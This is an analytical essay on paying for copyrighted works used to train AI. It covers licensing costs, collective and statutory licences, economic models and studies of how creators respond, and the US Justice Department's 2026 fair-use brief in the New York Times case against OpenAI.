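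These prices are not directly comparable. OpenAI's deal with News Corp covers new articles as well as old ones, so part of the price may be for answering questions about current events. HarperCollins included selected non-fiction books only if their authors consented. Warner's deals with the music generators Suno and Udio were part of settlements, so the threat of litigation probably affected the terms. Reddit disclosed its figure to investors before it went public in 2024.

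Licence fees usually go to whoever controls access to the material, who is often not the person who made it. Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* that Reddit requires users to grant it training rights as a condition of using the site. People answer questions there without being paid, so the incentive rationale gives little reason to pay them now. The same is true of much scientific writing. *Limitations of current copyright frameworks for large language models*, a paper on models trained on scientific literature, notes that researchers seldom receive direct financial returns from their articles. A licence fee for those articles mostly goes to the journal's publisher.

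### When a licence costs more than it is worth

Transaction costs are what the parties spend on finding each other, agreeing terms and making the payment. Write v for what a work is worth to the developer, s for the lowest price the owner would accept and t for the transaction cost. The two can make a deal that benefits both only if

v − s > t

In the earlier example, a book is worth 20 to a developer but negotiating a licence costs 50, so no licence is possible even if the owner would accept 5. An exemption lets the developer use the book anyway, which is the strongest economic case for one. The case fails when s is higher than v, however high the bargaining costs, because the owner then loses more from the use than the developer gains.

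The Anthropic settlement provides a rare measurement of part of the cost of finding and paying copyright owners. The administrator collected addresses from authors' organisations, more than 170 publishers, the Copyright Office and commercial databases, and sent notices that reached owners of 99.5 per cent of the listed works. It expected its work, including processing claims, to cost about $15 million, or $31 a work. That is small relative to a payment of $3,000 but would be prohibitive if the payment were $5. The cost would be higher for works in general, because every book on the list had a registration record and an identifying number, and nobody had to negotiate a price for each one.

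The value of an average work to a developer is harder to estimate. Suppose a developer would pay $1 billion for the right to use 15 trillion tokens, about as many as Meta used for Llama 3. At 1.3 tokens a word, a 100,000-word novel would be worth $8.67 and a 100-word forum comment less than one cent. Neither amount would cover $31 in costs. But a rights holder could license many works in a single contract. A publisher could charge about $87,000 for 10,000 such novels, and a forum could charge about $87 million for 10 billion such comments.

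The calculation wrongly treats all words as equally useful. HarperCollins obtained almost 600 times as much per title, presumably because carefully edited non-fiction is scarce and the buyer wanted particular books. An average price is more informative about most web pages, for which individual licences make no sense.

### Sag's objection about scale

In *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, Matthew Sag (2026) accepts that licensing can work for millions of rights, as it does for songs played on the radio, but argues that it cannot be extended to billions. He says the publicised deals cover a "tiny fraction" of the data that leading models need. He expects a market for access to valuable, concentrated sources such as Reddit, but none for the trillions of tokens that make up the rest.

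Sag is right that the number of deals proves little, since 280 contracts could cover most professional journalism and still leave out nearly all of the web. But one contract can cover a whole archive, and large publishers, record companies, picture agencies and social networks already hold a great deal of material under one owner or one set of terms. Licensing is therefore feasible for much of the professional work that depends on sales. Sag's objection applies mainly to scattered personal websites, whose writers mostly do not need the money to write, and a single exemption for everything would treat both kinds of work the same way.

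Books fall in between. Authors usually hold the training rights, as Meta discovered, and HarperCollins had to ask them individually. Publishers could acquire the rights in future contracts, which would reduce the cost of licensing but weaken authors' control.

In a 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at Berkeley, examined whether collective licensing could solve the problem. Her view seems closer to Sag's than to his opponents'. *At the boundary*, an introduction to a group of papers that includes hers, reports that she highlights "prohibitive transaction costs" along with complex normative, economic and practical problems. A collective licensing body can negotiate a price for a million owners, but it still has to identify them, decide what each should receive and pay them.

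### Collective licences

Several collecting societies have started to sell licences for AI training. Sweden's STIM announced one for music in September 2025. The Copyright Clearance Center in the United States and the Copyright Licensing Agency in Britain have also announced licences. Gervais and Finlay (2026), in *Collective Management*, argue that such bodies are "uniquely equipped" to help copyright owners earn money from AI. The Copyright Clearance Center, which stands to gain if they are right, published their paper.

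Voluntary schemes have limited coverage. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* reports that EU governments found such licences still rare in 2025. A society can license only the works of owners who join, and independent creators are the least likely to hear of the scheme or have time to sign up. A developer that buys the licence still faces claims from owners who haven't joined. Societies also have little bargaining power against a company that can deal directly with the largest publishers.

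A statutory licence would cover everyone, but owners could no longer refuse. Wolters Kluwer doubts that such a scheme can satisfy the three-step test in international copyright law. A scheme narrow enough to pass might be too restrictive to protect developers. An extended licence also covers non-members of the society that grants it, unless they opt out. In Europe, the society could license only works whose owners have validly reserved their rights, because Article 4 already permits commercial mining of the rest. Wolters Kluwer points out that owners would then have to opt out of the exception to be in the scheme, and opt out again to leave it.

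Nordic collecting societies may already be charging for uses that the law permits without payment. Lov & Data's *Licensing works for AI* (2026) examines whether this complies with EU rules on such societies. A developer may still find such a licence worth buying if it removes the risk of a lawsuit, but the fee then partly reflects how unclear the law is.

### Levies and India's proposal

Martin Senftleben, a law professor in Amsterdam, proposes in *Win-Win* (2025) to let developers train without permission but make providers of generative systems pay once they offer those systems on the market. Collecting societies would receive the money on authors' behalf. Wolters Kluwer cites his warning that payment in advance imposes the cost at the wrong point, before anyone knows whether the model will earn anything.

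The American law professor Frank Pasquale and his co-author Haochen Sun have proposed a levy on AI providers combined with an opt-out. Sag thinks that collective payment of this kind cannot work at internet scale either. His objection is stronger against distributing the money than against collecting it. A levy of 2 per cent on $50 billion of revenue would raise $1 billion from a few dozen companies, at little cost. An equal split would give each owner $1,000 per work if there were a million works, but only $1 if there were a billion, and in that case most of the money would go on making the payments. A workable levy would have to exclude very small claims or fund grants for new work, and with grants, payment would no longer depend on use.

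In December 2025 a committee set up by India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed a mandatory licence for AI training, covering all works to which a developer has lawful access. Copyright owners would have a right to royalties but could not refuse the use of their works. Developers would pay a share of the revenue from the systems they commercialise. A government-appointed body would set the rate, and one central organisation would collect the payments. Nasscom, the technology industry's association, dissented and asked for a text and data mining exception.

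Under India's plan, AI developers would not have to negotiate with each owner, and no owner could hold out for an excessive price. But officials would have to set the price with little market evidence of what the right to train on these works is worth. If they set it too low, the plan would be close to an unpaid exemption, and authors could not respond by withholding their books.

### Letting software negotiate

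AI itself could also reduce transaction costs. Jurcys and Fenwick propose that AI agents, programs that act on someone's behalf, negotiate access, credit and payment for creators and developers. If each negotiation cost a fraction of a cent, it would be worthwhile to license even works that don't justify a lawyer's fee. A simpler system called Real Simple Licensing already lets websites publish their terms in a form that software can read. According to Public Knowledge's *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War*, the system includes a collective organisation that can negotiate and collect royalties, giving developers a single point of contact.

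Jurcys and Fenwick acknowledge that agents could fail to coordinate, come into conflict or collude. For example, if thousands of authors use the same agent, it could raise all their prices together without any author agreeing to a cartel. Jurcys and Fenwick therefore want legal rules, technical standards and human supervision for these markets.

Some problems would remain even if negotiating licences were cheap. An agent has to establish that its client owns the work, which is difficult for a photograph that strangers have copied to a hundred sites. And if training is fair use, the agent can sell only material whose owner can block access to it.

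### Whether developers can afford to pay

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had a combined capital expenditure of about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. The Anthropic settlement equals about 0.4 per cent of that. Anthropic is a separate and smaller company, so the comparison indicates the scale of the industry's spending, not the burden on Anthropic. The cost of licences depends on the number of works and the price of each, both of which vary enormously.

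| Works licensed | At $3,000 each | At $100 each | At $1 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | $1.5 billion (0.4%) | $50 million (0.01%) | $500,000 (almost nothing) |
| 10 million | $30 billion (7%) | $1 billion (0.2%) | $10 million (almost nothing) |
| 1 billion | $3 trillion (over 700%) | $100 billion (24%) | $1 billion (0.2%) |

The percentages are the cost of one developer's licences as a share of the four companies' combined capital spending. Ten developers buying the same licences would pay ten times as much in total, and they might have to renew them every few years.

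Large developers could clearly afford to license millions of books at $100 each. They could not pay the settlement's price for every page on the web, but nobody could charge that much for an ordinary web page. The more serious obstacle is the cost of reaching owners, which the right-hand column leaves out. If it were $31 per owner, as it was for the books in the settlement, licensing a billion works at $1 each would require $31 billion in administration to deliver $1 billion in fees.

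Trump is therefore right that paying for everything is "not doable" if that means licensing every work on the web individually, but AI companies can pay to license professionally published books and news.

### Smaller developers

A fee that hardly affects Google could keep a new company out of the market. Licensing 100,000 books on HarperCollins's terms would cost $500 million, far more than most start-ups raise. *Limitations of current copyright frameworks for large language models* warns that relying on licences could leave only a few rich institutions able to build scientific models, partly because a handful of publishers control so much of the literature. According to Wolters Kluwer, the individual deals signed so far are creating a two-tier market.

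Suno's history supports the worry. Jurcys and Fenwick quote an early investor as saying "I probably wouldn't have invested in it" if the company had started out with record company deals. The investor was concerned about constraints on the product as well as cost. Suno trained without permission, grew, and then signed a licence with Warner. A large bill at the start might well have prevented the company from existing, but whether its success justifies training first and licensing later depends on what musicians lost in the meantime.

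The objection applies to fixed fees paid in advance, but much less to fees that rise with revenue. At 2 per cent of sales, a start-up with $5 million in sales would pay $100,000 and a company with $50 billion would pay $1 billion. Senftleben's levy and India's royalty both work roughly this way. Under such a fee, authors would bear some of the risk, because a developer that gives its model away or fails would pay them little or nothing.

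Voluntary licensing could also hurt small developers, because a rich competitor can pay for exclusive access. A compulsory licence open to everyone at the same rate would prevent that, and so would an exemption if the material is publicly accessible. If the exemption required lawful access, a start-up would still have to bargain with the owners of paywalled archives.

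## Economic models and measurements of what unpaid training does to creation

Exempting start-ups from licence fees costs musicians and authors some income, but the public loses new works only if creators respond by making fewer. Economists have studied how creators respond, using formal models and data from websites where people post pictures, answers and books.

### When new human work is scarce

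*Generative AI and Copyright* (Yang and Zhang, 2024) models a regulator, an AI company in a competitive market, and many creators of differing skill over two periods. At the start, the regulator sets a fee f that the company must pay for each work it trains on, with f = 0 representing an unpaid exemption. In each period, every creator makes a work by hand, makes one with the company's AI model, or makes nothing. Working by hand costs more, but the quality of AI-assisted work depends on the AI model, and the law may protect such work less. Between the periods, the company buys human work to improve its AI model.

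Write x for a creator's skill, which is also the chance that a handmade work turns out well. A good work earns b from its audience, making it costs k, and the company buys it for training with probability r. In the first period, a creator who works by hand can expect to gain

(b + r × f) × x − k

If the company has plenty of unused older material, r is close to zero for new works. A fee then makes the AI model more expensive to improve and gives creators almost no extra reason to work. Yang and Zhang prove that in this case charging no fee (f = 0) produces the best model, the highest creator income in the second period, and the greatest overall welfare. They place video generation in this category.

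If the older material has run out, as they think it largely has for text, the company needs what people make by hand in the first period. But the better the current model is, the fewer people work by hand. The table applies their formulas to their illustrative values. The fee is a third of what a good work earns from its audience, and the company buys every good new work.

| Quality of the current AI model (0 to 1) | Share working by hand without the fee | Share working by hand with the fee |
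|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 26% | 49% |
| 0.8 | 7% | 36% |
| 0.96 | None | 30% |

In the bottom row, creators make no new work under an exemption, so the company's free access to it is worthless. But if the fee is too high, the company stops buying, r falls to zero, and creators behave as they would without a fee. A moderate fee therefore does best in Yang and Zhang's numerical examples. They also find that, when data are scarce, a government that cares mainly about AI progress should set a higher fee than one that cares mainly about consumers. This counts against the argument that an exemption would help win the AI race.

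Yang and Zhang's result in favour of exemptions depends on their assumption that AI output is typically transformative rather than a direct substitute for the works used in training. In their model, a good work therefore earns the same however many others are on sale, and creators benefit from using better AI without ever losing readers to it. Adding substitution would weaken the case for f = 0. Their result for scarce data may also be too strong, because developers may need less new human text than the model assumes if better algorithms can replace it.

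### Selling to one powerful buyer

Dai and colleagues consider creators who have enforceable rights but face a single dominant AI firm. The firm offers each creator a price p per unit of effort, and the creator decides how much effort h to make. Effort costs the creator (c/2) × h², so each extra unit costs more than the last, and the creator's best choice is

h = p / c

Under an unpaid exemption, the training fee p is zero, so creators' effort h is zero too. But this result follows from the assumption that creators earn only training fees. That assumption fits someone who writes answers only to train chatbots, but a novelist also sells books to readers and would still make some effort without the fee.

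Under bargaining, a creator makes only half the socially ideal effort if their work is entirely original, sharing no habits or biases with anyone else's, and each unit of effort is worth 1 to the firm. Effort h is ideal when the next unit costs 1, so c × h = 1. But the firm must raise the price on every unit to obtain one more. Its total payment is c × h², so an extra unit costs it 2 × c × h, and it stops buying when that equals 1.

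Creators who follow the same conventions as many others lose less. Their work repeats itself, so when there are very many of them, the value of extra effort falls roughly in proportion to 1/h², where h is effort. If a firm buys less effort from them, the value of the next unit therefore rises quickly, and their effort settles at about 0.79 of the ideal (one divided by the cube root of two). Innovators' effort falls further below the social ideal, a difference Dai and colleagues call an "originality penalty". The term does not mean that the firm pays imitators more than innovators.

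They also predict that a good AI model can undermine itself over time. Creators who are less original rely on it more, their work becomes more alike, and the firm finds it harder to filter out the errors that their works share. The model can then deteriorate even if the firm keeps buying new human work.

Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that bargains for all creators together and pays each according to what their work contributes, with extra support for original work. An ordinary collecting society mainly saves negotiating costs, but this one would also have to counter the firm's market power. It would need to know how much effort each creator made and what that effort was worth, and the researchers acknowledge that they assume this information is available.

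In practice, several AI firms buy licences, and an author can license the same work to all of them unless a contract forbids it. Competition among buyers should therefore bring creators' effort closer to the ideal. Even with one buyer, original creators in this model put in half the ideal effort when they bargain over payment, and none when their work is used without payment.

### Outputs that depend on a particular work

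Liang and Lu propose changing the definition of infringement. Under their test, an output infringes a work if the AI system could not have produced it without that work in its training data. Write C for the full set of training works and g(C) for everything a system trained on them can produce. An output y infringes a work w when

y is in g(C), but y is not in g(C without w)

In a simple model, each work is a point on a line, and the system can produce anything between two existing works. With works at 0, 3 and 10, everything between 3 and 10 depends on the work at 10, and everything between 0 and 3 depends on the work at 0. Almost every new output therefore infringes an existing work. If another author publishes a work at 9, outputs between 3 and 9 no longer depend on any single work, so 60 per cent of the line becomes free to use.

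As works accumulate, the share of outputs that infringe depends on how often someone produces a work very different from all earlier works. Liang and Lu prove that this share shrinks towards zero if such breakthroughs are very rare and new works extend the existing range gradually in all directions. If breakthroughs keep occurring, a substantial share of outputs can still infringe however large the collection grows. They suggest that genre fiction may belong to the first type of market and literary fiction to the second.

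Liang and Lu do not model effort or payment, so the effect of their rule on incentives has to be inferred. The rule would give a strong claim to the author of a strikingly new novel and almost none to the author of a romance much like thousands of others. Yet the romance writer may lose more sales, as Judge Chhabria expected.

Liang and Lu show that when creators combine their works, their joint claim can cover outputs that none of them could claim alone. For example, an AI system may not need any single romance novel to write romances, but it might need the genre as a whole. A collecting society could therefore have a basis for charging even if its members individually did not. Testing whether a work was necessary would still be difficult, because retraining a large model without each disputed work costs far too much. Courts would have to rely on approximations, such as comparing the output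 with that of another system trained without the work.

### How payment can increase displacement

Payment for training can also reduce the number of people who buy human work. Luo and colleagues model a platform, such as a stock photography site, that sells the work of two creators, one better than the other, and offers an AI generator trained on that work. The platform sets one price for human work and another for AI output. A creator who leaves takes her training data with her, and the platform earns more if both stay.

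Write a for the creators' share of revenue, D for the number of people who buy from the weaker creator, P for the price of human work, R for revenue from AI output and K for the cost of staying on the platform. If the platform pays for training data, it splits a × R equally between the two creators, and the weaker one stays if

a × (D × P + R/2) ≥ K

If the platform does not pay for training, R/2 drops out of the formula and only sales can keep the creator on the platform. The platform then has to keep P low enough that people still buy her work. If it does pay for training, it can raise P, send her customers to the AI generator and still keep her data.

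In an example calculated from the model's formulas to show the size of the change, the two creators' works have qualities of 0.5 and 0.7, creators receive half of the revenue, and the AI generator would have no value without the creators' data.

| | Before AI | AI without payment | AI with payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of human work | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Price of AI output | – | 0.60 | 0.60 |
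| People buying from the weaker creator | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| People buying from the stronger creator | 40% | 30% | 5% |
| People buying AI output | – | 60% | 95% |
| Weaker creator's income | 0.030 | 0.020 | 0.143 |
| Stronger creator's income | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.159 |

In the model, paying creators for training eliminates the weaker creator's sales but multiplies her income by seven. Consumers are worse off because human work costs more and the platform charges AI users the full value they place on the output. Payment therefore backfires if it is meant to keep people buying human work, but not if it is meant to let creators cover their costs. The model assumes that the quality of creators' work is fixed, so it cannot show whether they would put less care into work used only to train AI.

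The result is also weak support for a statutory exemption. In this model, unpaid creators keep some customers only because the platform would lose the creators' data if they left. A law that let the platform keep training on their published work after they left would remove much of that protection.

*Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about payment. In its model, creators can make a work suited to their own niche at a cost, or have AI produce a random one for free. Without intervention, most of them use AI, which leaves too many works on some subjects and too few on others. A creator works by hand when sales plus any payment from the platform, minus the cost, exceed what a typical AI-made work earns. The platform can get more handmade work and increase its own profit by paying for works that are valuable to its audience,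 without having to detect which works are AI-made.

The two models differ mainly in what the platform pays creators for. In one, it pays them a share of AI revenue for supplying data, whether or not anyone buys their work, while in Chaimanowong's it pays them for work that people want.

### Three ways creators respond

All these models assume that creators respond to money. Yang and Zhang cite historical evidence for this, including Giorcelli and Moser (2020), who found that Italian states that gained copyright under French rule around 1801 went on to produce more new operas than states without it. But introducing copyright where none existed is a far bigger change than adding a training fee to what an author already earns from sales.

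Studies of AI itself often combine several responses, and an exemption affects each of them differently.

| Response | What creators do | What an exemption changes |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Hide work or make less because developers use it without paying | It directly removes their right to refuse or charge |
| Competition | Earn less, and perhaps give up, because people choose AI output | It adds to the loss only if unlicensed works make AI output better or cheaper |
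| Assistance | Use AI to make more or better work | It adds to the gain under the same condition |

### Photographers on Unsplash

The most direct test of withdrawal comes from Unsplash, a stock photography site whose pictures are free to use. In the summer of 2020, it released 25,000 of its roughly six million images as a dataset for training commercial AI systems. Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on* describes how Christian Peukert, Alexander Staub and three colleagues used the release to study whether AI training changes people's willingness to create. They compared photographers who had pictures in the dataset with those who did not.

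The photographers in the dataset left the site at a higher rate than usual, and uploads of new pictures slowed substantially. Professionals and more successful photographers reacted more strongly than amateurs. The incentive argument applies most strongly to professionals, because they are more likely to need income from their work to keep taking pictures.

In 2020 no widely available image generator could replace a stock photographer, so the photographers in this study were not leaving because they had already lost customers to AI output. They may have feared that they would, or objected to companies profiting from their pictures without paying.

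However, the photographers were already giving their pictures away, so they lost no sales from the release. Their reaction suggests that people care about control and fairness as well as income, but it doesn't show how a novelist who lives on royalties would respond. Photographers who leave Unsplash may also keep taking pictures and post them elsewhere. In that case, AI developers and the site's users lose access to new pictures, but the total number produced doesn't necessarily fall.

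The comparison could be biased in either direction. If Unsplash chose pictures from photographers whose careers were already changing, some of those photographers might have left anyway. If photographers outside the dataset also became worried and uploaded less, the true effect is larger than the difference between the groups.

A national exemption would also be less visible than a published list of images. Many creators would never learn that a developer had used their work, so fewer might react. But creators might instead all assume that developers had used their work, and many more might withdraw.

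### Digital artists on DeviantArt

In *Hiding From Generative AI*, Lin (2025) studied DeviantArt, an art-sharing website, after it introduced an AI image generator. Among artists who did not use AI, she compared digital artists, whose pictures a generator can learn from and imitate, with people who make crafts by hand. The comparison implied that the digital artists published 21 per cent fewer works than they otherwise would have.

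Competition from image generators probably contributed to the fall, although copyright concerns motivated the study and its title suggests that artists withdrew. An image generator can replace a digital illustration much more easily than a carved wooden bowl, so digital artists had more reason than craftspeople to expect lower demand. The 21 per cent figure is therefore an upper limit on what payment or a right to refuse could have reversed, provided that AI assistance played no part. It should not have played a part among artists who avoided AI.

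Lin also followed artists who posted on both DeviantArt and Instagram. The quality of each artist's published work did not change, so they were evidently not withholding only their best pictures from DeviantArt. She notes that a smaller supply of public art could slow the spread of ideas between artists and deprive developers of training data.

### Lost contributions and lost sales

Competition is clearer in programming questions and answers. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) compared Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, with Russian and Chinese equivalents whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where early versions of ChatGPT were less useful. Activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25 per cent relative to these sites within six months of ChatGPT's release. Experienced and inexperienced users both posted less, and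 the quality of posts changed little, so ChatGPT was replacing more than beginners' questions.

Most users who stopped posting on Stack Overflow probably did so because they could get an answer more quickly from a chatbot. The site does not pay people to answer questions, so a training fee paid to it would not necessarily bring them back. An exemption would affect posting mainly by changing how good chatbots are at programming.

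*Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?* (Gans, 2024) models people who contribute to a shared resource for the benefit of all. In the model, AI trained on their contributions takes over the easy ones, which gives people more incentive to provide those that take more work, and overall quality rises. The fall in posts by experienced Stack Overflow users fits poorly with this prediction, though a count of posts cannot show whether the remaining ones took more effort.

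Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied a large online marketplace for stock images after it began to accept AI-generated pictures. The number of pictures for sale grew rapidly and buyers benefited from the wider choice, but the number of sellers who did not use AI fell. AI helped some sellers produce more and pushed others out of the same market. Chaimanowong cites similar findings from a 2026 study of online creators, in which those who did not adopt AI lost the most attention from viewers, while some who adopted it cut their costs.

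Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, found that the number of new books released on Amazon had roughly tripled since language models became widely available. Average quality, judged by readers' use of the books, fell, but readers valued some of the new books. The total doesn't show how many human authors stopped writing, because AI-assisted titles far outnumber any books those authors would have written.

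None of these studies measures the effect of an exemption, because they compare markets with more and less AI, not licensed with unlicensed AI.

### What copying an author's books adds

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports an experiment that comes closer to separating the effects of copying from those of competition. Trained writers and leading AI models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors, and 159 readers compared the passages without knowing which ones people had written.

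When the AI models worked only from instructions and examples, expert readers strongly preferred the human passages. After the researchers trained a version of ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, the experts favoured the AI passages for both style and writing quality. Training and generation cost a median of $81 per author.

This is the best evidence that copying particular books can increase competition with their authors. If so, a right to refuse could protect authors' sales as well as their fees. But the experiment measures the effect of concentrated training on one author, and Japanese law already treats such training differently when its purpose is to reproduce that author's expression. The ordinary models in the experiment had probably also trained on many copyrighted books, so their weaker performance doesn't show how well a fully licensed model would perform. A reader's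 preference between two short passages is also weak evidence that they would buy an AI-written novel.

A narrower exemption could reflect this difference by permitting training on large, mixed collections but requiring a licence to tune a model on one author's work. This would require few negotiations, because a developer who wants to imitate a particular author already knows whom to ask.

### People who create more with AI

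AI also makes works easier to create, which is a benefit under the incentive rationale. Zhou and Lee (2024) examined more than four million works by over 50,000 users of an art-sharing site. Artists who adopted AI image generators produced about 25 per cent more work, and viewers became about 50 per cent more likely to mark their work as a favourite each time they saw it. The most novel works became more novel, but average novelty declined.

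Doshi and Hauser (2024) found a similar trade-off in an experiment with 293 writers of very short stories. Readers rated stories as about 8 per cent more novel when the writers could ask AI for up to five ideas, and weaker writers gained the most. But the stories that used AI were more similar to each other, and Dai and colleagues expect this kind of sameness to harm future AI models.

The legal status of AI output also affects how much people gain from making it. Yang and Zhang report a study of freelancing websites which found that prices for AI art projects fell by about 32 per cent after an American court held that AI-generated art cannot be copyrighted. A government can therefore encourage or discourage AI-assisted work by changing the law on outputs, without changing the rules on training.

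An exemption increases these gains only if it leads to better or cheaper tools than licensing would. Most artists will keep using an image generator if a licensing fee adds 2 per cent to its price, but they lose the whole benefit if the lack of an exemption keeps it off the market.

### Research that depends on data mining

The strongest evidence in favour of easier copying concerns academic research. Handke, Guibault and Vallbé (2015), in *Is Europe Falling Behind in Data Mining?*, compared countries and found that data mining made up a significantly smaller share of published research where academics needed the copyright owner's express consent. Among those countries, the ones with stronger rule of law had less data mining research, which suggests that researchers avoided it because they took the restriction seriously.

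The study shows an association rather than a proven effect, because countries with permissive rules may also differ in funding or computing skills. But the finding makes economic sense, since researchers seldom depend on royalties and a small project doesn't have time to ask every publisher for permission. The finding supports exemptions like the EU's Article 3, but it is much less informative about commercial models that compete with novelists.

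### Google Books and sales of printed editions

Copying can increase sales of the original. Nagaraj and Reimers (2023) studied the scanning of Harvard's library collection for Google Books, which took several years. Comparing books scanned earlier with those scanned later, they found that digitisation raised sales of printed editions by up to 8 per cent. Less popular books benefited more, other works by the same authors also gained, and small publishers brought out new editions of books they had discovered through the scans.

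Harvard allowed Google to scan only books whose copyright had expired, so the extra sales went to publishers, and no author needed them as an incentive to write. Nagaraj (2018) found a related benefit after Google digitised an American baseball magazine. Wikipedia editors reused material, especially pictures, more from its out-of-copyright issues than from those still protected.

Book sales increased because people who searched for a phrase discovered books containing it and could then buy printed copies. A chatbot that names the books behind an answer and links to them might have a similar effect, but one that summarises an article without sending the reader to it has the opposite effect. Dai and colleagues cite a 2026 field experiment in which Google's AI summaries reduced traffic to the publishers whose pages they summarised. Both services depend on copying at scale, so permission to copy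 does not by itself determine whether authors gain or lose readers.

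## The US Justice Department's national security argument and its wartime precedents

Economists are still trying to measure what an exemption would do, but on 1 September 2026 the US Department of Justice asked a federal court in Manhattan to treat training language models on copyrighted text as fair use, partly on national security grounds.

The Department made its case in a Statement of Interest, a brief that gives the government's view in a lawsuit it is not a party to. Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026) reports that the government had apparently never taken a side in the lawsuits over AI training. The brief does not bind the judge, Sidney Stein. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reports that the *New York Times*, OpenAI and Microsoft presented their arguments to him three days later.

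### The Department's reading of copyright's purpose

The Department of Justice reads the Constitution's copyright clause as meant to benefit the public. It accepts that authors need a financial incentive, but writes that copyright is "not just (or even primarily) about protecting financial incentives for original authorship". On this reading, courts should allow copying when liability would stifle creativity.

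The Department relies on *Twentieth Century Music v. Aiken*, a 1975 Supreme Court decision. It quotes the Court's statements that copyright's immediate effect is to pay authors and that its primary object is the public's benefit, but it omits the sentence between them, which says that the ultimate aim is "by this incentive, to stimulate artistic creativity for the general public good". Under that reasoning, payment is the means by which the public benefits, so a ruling that reduces authors' income serves the public only if enough new work still appears or something more valuable replaces it.

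The Department agrees with Judge Alsup that training is highly transformative under the first fair use factor. IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security* (2026) points out that the Department left open whether developers may acquire and store the works as they did, and whether outputs that reproduce those works infringe.

### Training, outputs and market dilution

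Judge Chhabria had suggested in *Kadrey* that a flood of AI-written books could count as market harm even if none of them infringed. The Department calls this reasoning "deeply flawed" and wants courts to judge training and output separately, each by its own effects. It argues that training replaces no sales because it shows nothing to the public. It also argues that an output that competes with an article without resembling its protected expression causes no harm under copyright law, because copyright doesn't protect genres. As a teenager, Joan Didion typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked, and the Department argues that by Chhabria's logic she would have owed him money every time she published.

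This argument could affect other cases. Market dilution is central to two recent lawsuits by book publishers, one against Google and one against Meta (Albanese, 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*).

The Department applies its distinction between training and outputs unevenly. It excludes competition from outputs when it assesses the harm done by training, but it counts the stories, songs and film scripts that people write with language models, which are also outputs, as public benefits of training. The Supreme Court lets judges consider public benefits under the fourth factor, but it tells them to compare those benefits with the money the copyright owner is likely to lose. Counting the benefits of outputs while ignoring the losses they cause makes a finding of fair use almost inevitable.

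Sag agrees with most of the Department's legal analysis, which closely follows his theory of non-expressive use, but thinks it separates training from outputs too sharply. He imagines a model trained only on the Harry Potter novels that reliably writes new stories with J.K. Rowling's characters, plots and expression. Those stories would be good evidence of why the developer copied the novels. Sag would analyse the two uses separately but let how a developer handles outputs influence the judgement on training. He has only infringing outputs in mind, and agrees with the Department that lawful competition is not a harm.

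The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, also separates the two uses, but its position is less favourable to OpenAI. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on 29 October the foundation asked for permission to file a brief supporting neither side. The foundation considers training probably fair, but not ChatGPT's practice of fetching web pages and reproducing them in its answers.

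### Security, foreign rivals and small publishers

The security argument takes up little of the twenty-page brief. The Department cites the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress and warned in 2022 that failing to adopt AI could hinder national security. The examples were intelligence analysis, drones and advice on targets. The Department adds that foreign adversaries want the same capabilities, and that legal obstacles to developing AI in the United States give an advantage to adversaries who don't face them.

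The auditors were concerned with whether the armed forces adopt AI, not how developers obtain newspapers and novels. The Department does not estimate how much worse a model would be, or how much later it would arrive, if its developer had to pay for those works. It also does not name China, where developers face copyright rules too, although enforcement is weak. The Next Web's *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight* (2026) notes that American companies would still have duties under the EU's AI Act if OpenAI won.

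Only one of the Department's examples connects security directly with the *Times*. The Department writes that officials can use language models to analyse the facts reported in the newspaper's articles. But anyone is already free to use facts, and training on old articles doesn't supply new ones. An official who needs this morning's report on a foreign army can buy a subscription.

The Department weakens its argument further in footnote 13, where it takes no position on whether licensing would be financially or logistically feasible. It claims only that paid licensing would "at least hamper innovation" and put American companies at a disadvantage against competitors in countries that do not consistently respect American intellectual property. This is much more modest than OpenAI's 2025 claim that the race would be effectively over without fair use. If licensing is feasible, requiring it would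 mainly mean some expense and some delay for the country, and the Department has estimated neither. According to Fischer and Flynn (2026), in *Scoop*, a similar criticism came from Vivek Shah, who runs Ziff Davis, a publisher that is also suing OpenAI. He thinks it is muddled to call licensing cumbersome without taking a position on whether it can work.

The Department's argument about competition is better. The Department fears that only the largest technology companies could afford licences, and that the fees would go disproportionately to old media companies with large archives. Techdirt's *The DOJ's AI Fair Use Brief Is Correct* (2026) treats this as the most important point in the brief and predicts that a ruling against fair use would drive smaller developers out of business, especially those who let anyone download their models. Fees that rise with revenue would avoid most of that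 danger.

The Department also expects language models to help small publishers compete with large ones. For example, a writer with little money could illustrate an article with an AI image instead of paying a photographer or buying a licence. This helps the writer but takes a sale away from the photographer, and many photographers run small independent businesses themselves.

### How the filing came about

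Unnamed sources told Fischer and Flynn that the brief surprised the Patent and Trademark Office and the Copyright Office. Fischer and Flynn also report that no career antitrust lawyers signed it alongside the senior officials, though career lawyers sign many such statements. These circumstances matter more for the claims about innovation and security, which the Department supports with little evidence, because the agencies that know the subject best apparently had no chance to check them. They don't affect whether the legal argument is correct.

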